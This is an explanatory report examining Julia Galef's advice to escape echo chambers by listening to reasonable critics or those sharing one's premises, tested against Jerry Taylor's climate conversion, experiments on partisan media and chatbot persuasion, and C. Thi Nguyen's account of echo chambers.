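# Julia Galef's advice on escaping an echo chamber: listen to critics you find reasonable

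## What does Galef advise, and why?

Julia Galef is an American writer and podcaster who focuses on how people reason and how they could reason better. She studied statistics at Columbia University, started the podcast *Rationally Speaking* with a co-host in 2010, and in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. She was its president until 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. The Center grew out of the rationalist community, a loose network that formed around two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, from about 2007 to study cognitive biases and decision-making. Some members later turned to the dangers of advanced AI, and others to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most.

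In chapter 12 of her first book, *The Scout Mindset* (Penguin Random House, April 2021), Galef advises people in echo chambers to look for critics they find reasonable, or critics who share their premises or goals. By "echo chamber" she loosely means a setting where you hear mostly views you already hold. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves the term for groups that also teach their members to distrust outsiders.) The usual advice to people in an echo chamber is to listen to the other side. Galef thinks this often hardens their opinions, because they hear the wrong representatives of that side.

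### Scouts and soldiers

The advice rests on a distinction between two motives. Galef uses "soldier mindset" for reasoning that aims to defend what you already believe. She told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape, in the episode *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, that she took the image from everyday English, in which people shoot down arguments, buttress positions and concede points, as if changing your mind meant losing ground. Scout mindset is the desire to see things as they are, whether or not they suit you. A scout may hope to find a bridge across the river but draws one on the map only if it is there. Both terms apply only to how you decide what to believe. A company founder can be unsure what is true, pick a plan anyway and stick to it until the next quarterly review.

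Galef came to think that motive matters more than skill. After several years of running workshops, she concluded that knowing how to reason "wasn't the cure-all I thought it was", as quoted in the anonymous *Book Review: The Scout Mindset*. Part of her evidence is a survey by Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, who measured Americans' scientific knowledge and reasoning ability and asked for their views on climate change. Among the lowest scorers, about 33 percent of both liberals and conservatives believed in human-caused warming. Among the highest scorers, nearly all liberals did, but only 20 percent of conservatives did.

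Galef told Carroll that she doubts a popular reading of these numbers, that clever people are better at fooling themselves. She thinks people who score well also tend to follow politics more closely, so they know better which answer their side expects. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show what would happen to any one conservative who learned more science, but it does show that knowledge is poor protection against partisan bias. If motive is the main obstacle, more facts from the other side will do little on their own, and who presents them will matter a good deal.

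### Whom to listen to

Galef opens the chapter on echo chambers with two attempts to follow the usual advice, a media swap in Michigan and an experiment on Twitter. Neither brought the participants closer to the other side. She blames the way people select their sources. Unless you make an effort, you hear from people who start arguments with you and from the most popular figures and outlets on the other side. People who start arguments are more disagreeable than average. *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (2021), by the rationalist writer Rob Bensinger, relays her point that popular figures are often the ones who cheer for their own side and mock or caricature yours.

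Neither filter has much to do with the quality of anyone's arguments. *When Breaking Out of the Echo Chamber Doesn't Stop Polarization*, an article on the evangelical website The Gospel Coalition, gives the example of a fan of the conservative television host Sean Hannity who tunes in to his liberal counterpart, Rachel Maddow, or the reverse. The viewer is usually shocked by the host's condescension, and learns something about the host but very little about why millions of sensible people vote the other way.

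Galef advises listening to "people who make it easier to be open to their arguments ...", a line that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*. One such group is reasonable people, who admit nuance, acknowledge where they are unsure and argue in good faith. Her example is r/FeMRADebates, a Reddit forum where feminists and men's rights activists argue about gender. The forum's rules told members not to insult anyone, not to generalize about the other camp, and to state their disagreements with specific people or views. In the early years, this got hostile groups talking and let members hear their opponents' arguments with little mockery. The anonymous reviewer, who spent a lot of time on the forum, has been less impressed with it since, and suspects that moderate members left and those who stayed were more extreme, a process rationalists call evaporative cooling.

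Galef also recommends listening to people who share your intellectual premises. The Gospel Coalition applies this advice to its own readers. A Christian who wants to reconsider capital punishment could talk to a believer who accepts the same doctrines but reaches a different conclusion. They would then disagree about a particular step in the reasoning, and would have a fair chance of finding it.

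People who start from different premises may still learn from each other if they share goals. Galef writes that feeling "on the same team in some important way" makes this possible even across very different worldviews. For the same Christian readers, such a teammate might be someone outside the faith who supports the same policy for other reasons.

For this reason, Galef is wary of the lesson that admirers draw from Abraham Lincoln's "team of rivals", that leaders should surround themselves with opponents. The historian Doris Kearns Goodwin made the phrase famous as a description of Lincoln's cabinet, to which he appointed his competitors for the Republican nomination. Galef objects that dissent "isn't all that useful from people you don't respect", or from people who have so little in common with you that they would deny being on your team at all.

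Earlier in the book, in a chapter on the signs of a scout, Galef offers a test. She asks whether readers can name anyone who criticizes their beliefs, profession or way of life and whom they still consider thoughtful. This report will call such people good critics. For readers who can't name one, Galef allows a weaker version, which is to name reasons for disagreeing with them that they would consider reasonable. She asks for names because nearly everyone feels objective, so the feeling is no evidence that they are, and she wants conduct that a person can point to.

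The book closes with a list of habits, from which she suggests picking two or three. One habit is to find a writer, outlet or other source that disagrees with you but has "a better-than-average shot at changing your mind", because you find them reasonable or because you have some common ground. Either reason is enough, so the requirement is fairly loose. Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist, recommends something similar in *Think Again* (2021), a "challenge network" of thoughtful critics whom you invite to question your thinking. Unlike Galef's critics, who may be authors who have never heard of you, Grant's respond directly to your ideas.

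### Why good critics are not enough

Galef warns that listening takes "mental effort, emotional effort, and, above all, patience", even with the right critic. People assume that two reasonable parties arguing in good faith should settle a disagreement quickly, and when they cannot, each decides that the other is irrational. She thinks such failures have more ordinary explanations.

One reason is that people misunderstand each other's views. Galef retells a story from the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who met a woman astonished that he believed in evolution, which she thought only crazy people did. As they talked, it became clear that she badly misunderstood the theory. Galef then asks readers how many absurd-sounding ideas they have dismissed after hearing only a thirty-second version.

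Bad arguments also inoculate people against good ones. Someone who first meets a position through a weak argument is apt to mistake a later, stronger argument for the same one and stop listening. Years of exposure to the other side's loudest representatives, the critics people encounter by default, therefore do lasting harm by leaving people less able to hear its best ones.

Finally, beliefs depend on one another, so changing one means changing others. Jerry Taylor, a former climate sceptic whose change of mind Galef recounts in the book, gave an example to David Roberts in *The arguments that convinced a libertarian to support aggressive action on climate* (2015). Many conservatives, he said, grouped climate change with the panic over population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, as another predicted apocalypse that never came. To take warming seriously, such a person has to reconsider how often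 environmentalists are right, and probably which experts deserve trust, which is a lot to ask of one conversation.

### Jerry Taylor changes sides

Taylor's conversion took years and was complete well before *The Scout Mindset* appeared, so he was not following Galef's advice, though his story can fit it. From 1991 to 2014 he worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where he wrote talking points for sceptics and debated climate activists on television. In *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?*, Taylor (2019) recalled arguing that warming was real but probably modest, and that reducing emissions would cost far more than it was worth.

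Two of the people who helped change Taylor's mind closely match Galef's description. One was Jonathan Adler, a friend who had run the climate work at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. Adler wrote a paper that accepted the sceptics' figures. Even if the gains from burning fossil fuels roughly equal the damage, he argued, libertarians do not let a company wreck a neighbour's property because the company gains more than the neighbour loses. They reject that argument outright in every other context. "I just never thought of it that way", Taylor told Roberts. Adler, who calls himself a "fellow recovered climate policy skeptic" in Reason's *Confessions of a Former Climate Skeptic*, still argues that a principled commitment to property rights is a reason to take climate change seriously.

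Bob Litterman, a former head of risk management at Goldman Sachs, came to Taylor's office with an argument from finance. Nobody knows how bad climate change will be, and the possibilities run from mild to catastrophic. Investors facing such a range don't plan only for the likeliest outcome, or they would keep all their money in shares. They pay a great deal to avoid a risk they can't diversify away. Climate change is such a risk because no investment would compensate the world for the damage, so it makes sense to hedge against it even if the sceptics are right about the most likely amount of warming. Taylor recalled to Sharon Lerner in *How a Professional Climate Change Denier Discovered the Lies* that he said "there's nothing but rubble here" after Litterman left.

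Adler and Litterman both argued from common ground with Taylor. They accepted his estimate of the probable damage but reached the opposite conclusion from principles he already held, about property in Adler's case and risk in Litterman's. Litterman also sat on the board of the World Wildlife Fund, so he was not simply an ally from Taylor's own camp. In a podcast interview that Bud Ward excerpted in *In his own words* (2017), Taylor called Litterman a "soft libertarian" and said that watching his own position fall apart was "kind of invigorating".

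Joe Romm's example is harder to reconcile with this advice. Romm, a climate activist, debated Taylor on television in the early 2000s. Taylor claimed on air that James Hansen, the climate scientist who testified to the US Senate in 1988, had predicted about four times as much warming as followed. In the green room afterwards, Romm asked Taylor whether he had read the testimony recently and dared him to check it. Romm added that Taylor should feel free to keep being a hack if he wanted to. This account is Taylor's, from On the Media's *How to Turn Climate Change Skeptics Into Advocates*.

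Taylor went back to the testimony. Hansen had given several scenarios, and the temperature forecast for the one that matched actual emissions was almost exactly right. Taylor then asked the sceptical scientists who had been making the argument what he was missing, and they seemed to know about the problem already. He started checking their other claims, found similar problems, and retreated from scientific arguments to economic ones.

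Galef tells people not to rely on critics like Romm, who started the argument and called Taylor a hack. But Taylor did not need to trust or like Romm, because their dispute was about a public document that anyone could check. Respect for the critic probably matters more when the critic wants you to see a whole question differently, as Litterman did, than when a claim is that easy to settle. Taylor was also an unusual listener, who wanted strong opponents whether or not they were congenial. He told Arianna Skibell in *Ex-skeptic on the libertarian case for climate action* (2017) that his ambition at Cato was "to wrestle with the best and the brightest on the other ...".

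It is unclear how much Romm mattered, because Taylor's accounts vary. When he spoke to Roberts in 2015, he began with the strengthening science, gave Adler's essay as the start of what really changed things, and did not mention Romm. Two years later he began with Romm when he spoke to Lerner and to On the Media. When he spoke to Skibell, he named the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman before Adler. Weitzman had argued that the cost-benefit case for doing nothing fails once you properly count small chances of disaster, and Taylor could no longer find a specialist in climate economics to defend that case. These accounts don't contradict each other, and interviews leave things out. But Taylor was looking back on a decade of gradual change, and could have made almost any of these steps look decisive.

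Other explanations for Taylor's switch have little to do with good critics. By the time he changed sides, the Supreme Court had authorized federal regulation of carbon emissions, so a libertarian could prefer a carbon tax as the lesser evil. A 2015 E&E News profile described him as a hard-nosed debater who enjoys positions that others reject, and quoted an opponent who thought Taylor mainly wanted to prove himself the smartest person in the room. But changing sides meant leaving Cato, which had no room for an advocate of a carbon tax, and he founded his own think tank, the Niskanen Center. Kling suspects that soldier mindset survives partly because groups do well by rewarding loyalty and stifling dissent, and a person with fewer options than Taylor might have kept quiet.

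One such conversion can show that a committed professional is able to change sides, and suggest how, but it can't show how often the method works. The anonymous reviewer's main complaint about *The Scout Mindset* is that Galef relies almost exclusively on anecdotes and doesn't count the people who did the same things and failed. Taylor's case is extreme even among anecdotes. Reckonings, the podcast that Ward excerpted, billed him as the only paid climate sceptic who had ever changed sides. His younger brother James, whom he introduced to the Heartland Institute, has not changed his mind, even though Taylor has. Taylor told Lerner that they agree to disagree and do not discuss it.

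In a 2016 George Mason University survey, 21 percent of American weathercasters said they had changed their opinions about climate change since 2011. Most of them credited new peer-reviewed research, scientists' growing certainty, and the influence of climate scientists and meteorologists, as Columbia University's Earth Institute reports in *What Changes Minds About Climate Change* (2017). This is encouraging for Galef's advice, because a fellow meteorologist is a critic with whom a weathercaster has plenty in common. But the weathercasters also credited the evidence, and their answers don't show how much their opinions would have changed if a stranger had shown them the same research.

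## Do experiments show that the choice of critic matters?

To test whether the choice of critic matters, researchers would have to present the same disagreement through different critics and compare the results. Neither of the two attempts described at the start of Galef's chapter did this. In the smaller one, a Michigan magazine recruited a liberal couple and a conservative man to exchange news sources for a week. The couple were professors who liked NPR, the New York Times and the website Jezebel. The man was a retired engineer who supported Donald Trump and read the Drudge Report. All three decided that the other side was "even more biased, inaccurate, and grating" than they had thought, according to a passage from the book quoted in the anonymous *Book Review*. The exchange illustrates a problem, but it was too small and short to show how common that problem is.

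### The Twitter experiment

The Twitter experiment was far larger. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group from each party $11 to follow an automated account (a bot) for a month. Democrats were offered a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. Each bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations, nonprofits and opinion leaders. The researchers didn't say in advance what the messages would be. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. To check that people were looking at them, the researchers also had the bots post a picture of an animal twice a day and delete it just before the weekly survey. About 65 percent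 of invited Democrats and 57 percent of invited Republicans agreed to follow a bot.

Everyone responded to the same ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Researchers call this backfire, meaning a shift away from a view someone has just encountered. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, too little to distinguish from no change.

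In the reviewer's paraphrase, Galef says the conservatives became "dramatically" more conservative. Bail and colleagues wrote "substantially", and even that is too strong for a shift of 0.12 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, which would justify a stronger word, but only 53 people did so. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the tweets had no influence on anyone who paid less attention and so attributes the whole difference between the two groups to those 53.

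The result fits Galef's explanation that people hear the wrong representatives of the other side, but the experiment didn't test it. Nobody followed a bot that retweeted only moderates or people the other party respects, so we can't tell whether such a bot would have done better. Bail and colleagues raise a similar possibility. Their bots showed people only prominent figures, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and resentment of elites may have made the backfire worse. But they could not identify the cause, and they also suggest that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities, whom the liberal bot retweeted.

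The Democrats are also a problem for Galef's explanation. Their bot retweeted the same sort of prominent people, and they hardly moved.

### Backfire is not the usual result

Later experiments suggest that ordinary partisan sources don't regularly push people away from the views they promote. If they did, finding better sources would be urgent. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. He invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets and others to up to four conservative ones, and left a control group alone. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet without being paid. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

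Levy was mainly interested in affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side as distinct from disagreement with its policies. He measured it partly by asking people how warmly they felt toward each party, from 0 to 100 degrees. The gap between the two ratings was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered the other side's outlets than among people offered their own side's. For those who subscribed, the difference was 0.96 degrees. These effects are small compared with the gap's growth from 1996 to 2016, which was between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees, depending on the sample. Political opinions did not change detectably.

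This is awkward for Galef's advice, because Levy's outlets included MSNBC and Fox News, the kind of popular partisan sources that are supposed to put people off, yet exposure to them made participants slightly less hostile. But Levy's participants had some choice. They could choose the Wall Street Journal over Fox News and scroll past whatever annoyed them, while Bail and colleagues paid people to read whatever the bot sent. Some of Levy's participants may therefore have selected their critics as Galef recommends, without anyone telling them to.

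Other researchers have found less of an effect, or none. *Perspective-Taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, 2022) summarizes several of these studies. Guess and Coppock presented people with opposing views in a series of survey experiments and found that this did not backfire. In another experiment, Guess and others paid people to make HuffPost or Fox News their browser's homepage. Feelings toward the parties did not change, but trust in mainstream media fell, and was still lower up to a year later. Showing people less of their own side doesn't seem to help much either. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of like-minded content in people's feeds, but polarized attitudes did not fall as expected.

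The most troublesome result for Galef comes from a television experiment. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid 304 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. A control group of 459 viewers kept their usual habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. PolitiFact reports that after four weeks they knew more about Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden than the control group. The published paper, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), reports that their attitudes also became more moderate.

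The attitude changes were modest. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports slightly larger ones from a field experiment in which people watched about 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. But both experiments changed attitudes more than a typical political campaign does. The 2025 paper cites a study in which about 140 political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, mostly from people's own side, had a negligible effect.

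Few regular Fox viewers would have called CNN a reasonable critic. Some recorded Fox while they watched CNN so they could watch Fox later, according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. Yet the viewers learned from a source they probably would not have chosen, much as Jerry Taylor learned from Joe Romm.

However, Broockman and Kalla paid the Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN. Galef says that listening takes patience, and the pay gave viewers a reason to keep watching even without it. Outside an experiment, a Fox viewer who dislikes CNN changes the channel, so liking a source may matter mostly because it keeps people listening long enough to learn something. That would be a good reason to follow Galef's advice, but a more modest one than hers.

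People may also be poor judges of sources they haven't tried. Peterson and Kagalwala's *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* uses browsing records to show that Americans have hostile views of the other party's news outlets but rarely visit them. They argue that these views rest on inaccurate stereotypes, and that exposure can improve them when it contradicts the stereotype. The three people in Michigan had the opposite reaction, but the paper still gives a reason to be cautious about ruling out an outlet as unreasonable.

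### Changing only the source

Two recent experiments used chatbots to change who seems to be speaking while keeping the rest of the conversation much the same, which Bail and colleagues could not do. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus of academic economists on at least one of six questions. For example, some thought that tax cuts pay for themselves, and others that rent control works as its supporters hope. Each person then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the consensus view and stay truthful.

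Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. The strongest version included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Only 22 percent of people who read the strongest warning completely reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who read no warning.

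This is the best experimental support for Galef's general idea. The same system, with the same instructions, persuaded people less when they thought it was on the other side. In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which looks a lot like soldier mindset and may partly explain the difference.

Even so, a source that people had just learned to distrust still moved them most of the way, and the message didn't backfire. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared a distrusted source with an ordinary one, not one that people especially respected, so their experiment shows that distrust makes a source less persuasive but not how much you gain by seeking out a critic you admire.

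A 2021 experiment by Spitz and colleagues, which Saveski and colleagues also summarize, came closer to that comparison by attributing opposing views to various people. When the speaker was a celebrity, whether people liked that celebrity made no difference to their willingness to change their opinions. Opinions moved further apart when the speaker was an expert. These results suggest that being likeable or well qualified is not enough, though they aren't a fair test of Galef's advice, because liking a celebrity is very different from finding a critic thoughtful.

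The other chatbot experiment comes closer to her advice about common ground. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on a political issue they chose. Each then discussed it with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. A chatbot that played a member of the participant's own party but disagreed with them is a rough stand-in for the critic who shares your starting point.

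Kim and colleagues compared each kind of conversation with the most comfortable one, in which a member of your own party agrees with you. After people talked to a disagreeing member of their own party, the gap between their warmth toward the two parties was 3.1 degrees smaller, mainly because they had cooled toward their own. Talking to an agreeing member of the other party reduced the gap by 5.3 degrees, mostly by making people warmer toward that party. Talking to a disagreeing member of the other party also seemed to reduce it, by 3.0 degrees, but that result disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

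None of the conversations changed people's positions on the issue. A month later, nearly all the other effects had disappeared, except that people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still thought their party's views were further from their own.

Galef's advice suggests that a disagreeing ally should have more effect than a disagreeing opponent. People did not even enjoy talking to the ally more. Compared with agreeable conversations within the party, satisfaction fell by 0.80 points on a five-point scale when an ally disagreed and by 0.71 when an opponent did. But belonging to the same party is not much common ground. Jonathan Adler shifted Jerry Taylor's view by arguing from a principle about property that Taylor already held, and a chatbot playing a fellow Republican may not argue from shared principles. Four short exchanges also leave little time for the slow revision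 that Galef describes.

Kim and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of some conversations to surprise. People expect opponents to disagree, so another disagreeing opponent tells them nothing new. In *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) showed people identical information about the likely outcome of the 2024 presidential election from different media sources. They also give surprise a role, and argue that earlier work on partisan bias had largely overlooked how it affects belief. If surprise does matter, a reasonable critic from the other side may help partly because you didn't expect one, and might help less once you got used to them. Kim and colleagues list unusual warmth and reasonableness among the surprises that future studies should test. Their chatbots were all civil, so their study doesn't show what effect a rude one would have had.

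### Hostility and friendship

Some evidence on hostility comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 users a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some users and added about 11 a day for others. Users who saw fewer of them became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder and reported more anger and sadness while reading.

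The added posts matched the reader's own politics, so a Democrat saw more Democrats attacking Republicans. This result therefore doesn't prove that rude critics harden people. It is relevant to Galef's complaint that popular figures mock the other side, although the harm falls on their own fans. If your feed is full of allies sneering at the opposition, you will probably find it harder to listen to critics, whichever ones you choose.

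*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) is more relevant to critics people didn't choose to hear. In a survey experiment, participants saw social media comments that either supported or opposed an organization's position on race. Opposing comments made people less willing to discuss politics with conservatives, the commenters' side, while supportive ones had little effect. But the opposing comments also moved people's racial attitudes away from the organization's position and reduced donations to it. Galef seems to be right to expect such critics to be bad company, but they could still change people's views.

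Saveski and colleagues tried to make opposing views easier to take in without changing the views. They built a browser extension that replaced a person's Twitter feed with that of a real user on the left or the right, and 1,611 people tried it. Before the first swap, half of them saw a line suggesting that they think of a time they had disagreed with a friend if they came across views different from their own.

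People shown an opposing feed on its own rated their ability to understand why someone might hold such views 11 points lower, out of 100, than people shown a feed from their own side, but they were 16 points more interested in talking to the feed's owner. Adding the line about a friend to an opposing feed raised the understanding rating by about 8 points. Saveski and colleagues suggest that the line may have made the owner seem to have more in common with the reader, which is close to Galef's reason for seeking common ground.

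The plausible range for the estimate runs from almost nothing to 15 points. The participants had also chosen to install the extension, and 91 percent of them leaned left. The result is still encouraging for Galef, because a single sentence changed how people approached a stranger's feed without changing the feed itself. Perhaps listeners can supply some of what she looks for in a critic.

### Liking, persuasion and accuracy

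Some of these researchers measured whether people came to like the other side more, some whether people changed an opinion, and a few whether people became more accurate. A dash in the table marks an outcome outside the main results described above.

| Study | Liking the other side | Changing an opinion | Becoming more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | – | Republicans moved slightly right; no clear change in Democrats | – |
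| Levy | Slightly less hostility | No detectable change | – |
| Broockman and Kalla | – | More moderate attitudes | Better knowledge of Trump's positions, less belief in misinformation about Biden |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | – | Large change, smaller after a warning of bias | Same measure, with economists' consensus as the standard |
| Kim and colleagues | Less dislike, gone after a month | No change | – |
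| Piccardi and colleagues | About 2 degrees either way | – | – |
| *The Influence of the Vocal Few* | Less willingness to talk with conservatives | Attitudes moved toward the critics | – |
| Saveski and colleagues | Understanding and interest in talking, not liking | – | – |

Galef cares about accuracy, as a scout cares about having a correct map. Levy's participants came to like the other side a little more, which is valuable for other reasons, but their opinions didn't change. Even a change of opinion doesn't show that someone's beliefs have become more accurate. The Republicans who followed a liberal bot became more conservative, but that experiment doesn't show whether their beliefs became less true.

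In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, being persuaded meant becoming more accurate only because the researchers had chosen questions with an expert consensus and told the chatbot to argue for it truthfully. They point out that people can also use such systems to spread falsehoods and conspiracy beliefs. A listener who trusts a critic will also accept that critic's mistakes more easily.

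## Can choosing reasonable critics keep you inside the echo chamber?

Galef leaves you to decide which critics are reasonable, and you will decide with the same biases that her advice aims to correct. Someone who wants large tax cuts may find critics who want slightly smaller cuts the most reasonable. An economist who opposes any cut will probably seem more extreme, so that person could follow the advice for years without listening to such an economist.

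People misjudge sources in this way even when accuracy pays. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to guess which coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category, and to give their opinions on political statements. Participants also saw answers from four sources, which were presented as other people but were algorithms. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one source classified 80 percent of the shapes correctly, while the other did no better than chance, getting half right. After every shape, participants learned who had been right.

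They were told that good performance would earn a bonus, then chose whose answers to see on new shapes. The 97 people who had correctly worked out who shared their politics chose the like-minded guesser 30 percent of the time and the accurate source with opposing politics 24 percent of the time. They also rated the guesser as better at shapes than the accurate source.

Nobody gets such prompt feedback on political commentators, so the bias is probably worse outside the laboratory. But participants were more discerning about the two sources whose politics opposed their own, choosing the accurate one nearly twice as often as the guesser. This is mildly encouraging for Galef, because it suggests that people who look among their opponents can tell better sources from worse ones.

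### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The harm this bias does depends on why someone isn't hearing the other side. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that Galef's looser term covers. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends they chose for being funny. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders all the time but have learned to distrust them, and that distrust is part of what makes someone a member.

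Exposure to outside views can burst a bubble, because the people inside have no particular reason to dismiss what they hear. In an echo chamber, it may have no effect or backfire. Nguyen's main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose followers regularly read mainstream news and rejected it. A leader can also tell followers in advance what critics will say. When the critics say it, followers are not persuaded and the leader looks more reliable. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption.

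Nguyen imagines a teenager who grew up in such a group. She investigates new sources diligently, but she judges each one by what her family taught her, so investigating takes her further from the truth. To escape, she would have to suspend all her beliefs about whom to trust and start again, but she has no reason to think she needs to. Nguyen concludes that the teenager must first come to trust an outsider.

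His example is Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront. By 19, Black had a radio show and was a star of the white nationalist movement. After Black started at New College of Florida in 2010, many students shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. The journalist Eli Saslow, who wrote a book about Black, said in Fresh Air's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement* (2018) that the students behind these invitations wanted to build a relationship rather than argue a case, and that change came slowly. Black publicly renounced white nationalism in 2013, according to Abrams Books' *The Klansman's Son* (2024).

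In *Escape the echo chamber*, a popular version of the argument, Nguyen argues that dinner can affect someone's views on race because goodwill is a general trait. You can't infer a mechanic's politics from their skill, but someone who treats you kindly is more likely to be honest with you too. This is reasonable, although the participants who thought their political allies were good at the shape task were also extending trust from one area to another.

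Black's story supports Galef's view that it is easier to learn from people you like. It also shows a limit of her advice, because Black did not look for a reasonable critic. Stevenson approached Black first, and Nguyen thinks members of an echo chamber can't start this kind of escape on their own. Trust was also not the only thing that mattered. Publishers Weekly's *Rising Out of Hatred*, a review of Saslow's book, mentions that Black also began a relationship with a woman who used scientific studies to challenge Black's racial doctrines.

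Nguyen may be too pessimistic about exposure to outside views. He follows Jamieson and Cappella in treating Fox News as part of the same echo chamber, yet when Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, the viewers became more moderate. Perhaps few viewers distrust outsiders as thoroughly as his definition of an echo chamber requires.

Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air* (2025), object that definitions like Nguyen's fit almost every social group, and that people with limited time need such groups to get by. Nguyen accepts that distrust can be sensible, and writes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people. Whether distrust is sensible depends on whether the outsiders deserve it, which is hard to judge from inside the group.

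### How distrust makes an argument backfire

An invented example shows how much trust can matter. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a planned tram line will reduce traffic, and then someone argues that it will. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, you estimate how likely this person would be to argue for the tram if the line would reduce traffic, and how likely if it wouldn't. You then divide the first number by the second and multiply your odds by the result.

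| What you think of the source | Multiply the odds by | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would argue for the tram whether or not it works | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Twice as likely to argue for it if it works | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Half as likely to argue for it if it works | ½ | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The source who would argue for the tram regardless is like a party spokesperson, whose support is no evidence either way. The source who takes you to 33 percent is a critic you trust to notice whether trams work. The last row applies if you believe the tram's builder campaigns only for lines too weak to win approval on their merits, so the builder's support is evidence against the tram.

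All three listeners hear the same words and reason correctly from what they believe about the source. Backfire therefore doesn't require wounded pride or anger, and distrust could partly explain why Republicans who followed Bail and colleagues' liberal bot moved right. But distrust has to be severe to cause backfire. Ordinary suspicion brings the multiplier closer to 1, which makes a source less persuasive without reversing its effect. This fits the experiments, in which backfire was uncommon and people who had read a warning about ChatGPT's bias still moved most of the way toward its view.

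The table counts only the fact that someone made an argument. If you can follow the argument and check its steps, it is evidence no matter who makes it. Trust still matters, because you usually rely on the speaker not to leave out anything important. The formula doesn't correct for misplaced trust, so if you mistake a spokesperson for an impartial expert, you will go to 33 percent when you should have stayed at 20.

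### When the critic shares your mistake

If you choose critics because they share one of your premises, they will accept it whether or not it is true, so their agreement shouldn't change your confidence in it. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses a group of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Even if each peer reached that belief independently, the group is unanimous because of how its members were chosen.

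The Christian in The Gospel Coalition's example, who discusses capital punishment with a fellow believer, might correct a mistake about punishment but is unlikely to discover one in the doctrines they share. Jerry Taylor's favourite critics had the same limitation. Because Adler and Litterman accepted his estimate of the damage from warming, neither could show him that it was too low. It was Romm who prompted him to look at the science again.

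On the other hand, disagreement is more informative when it comes from critics who share common ground with you. You expect an ally to agree with you, so when one doesn't, you can't easily attribute it to bias.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that you should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you consider as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch many horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you were 70 percent sure you were right each time you disagreed, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge without ever having checked a result, which Elga finds absurd.

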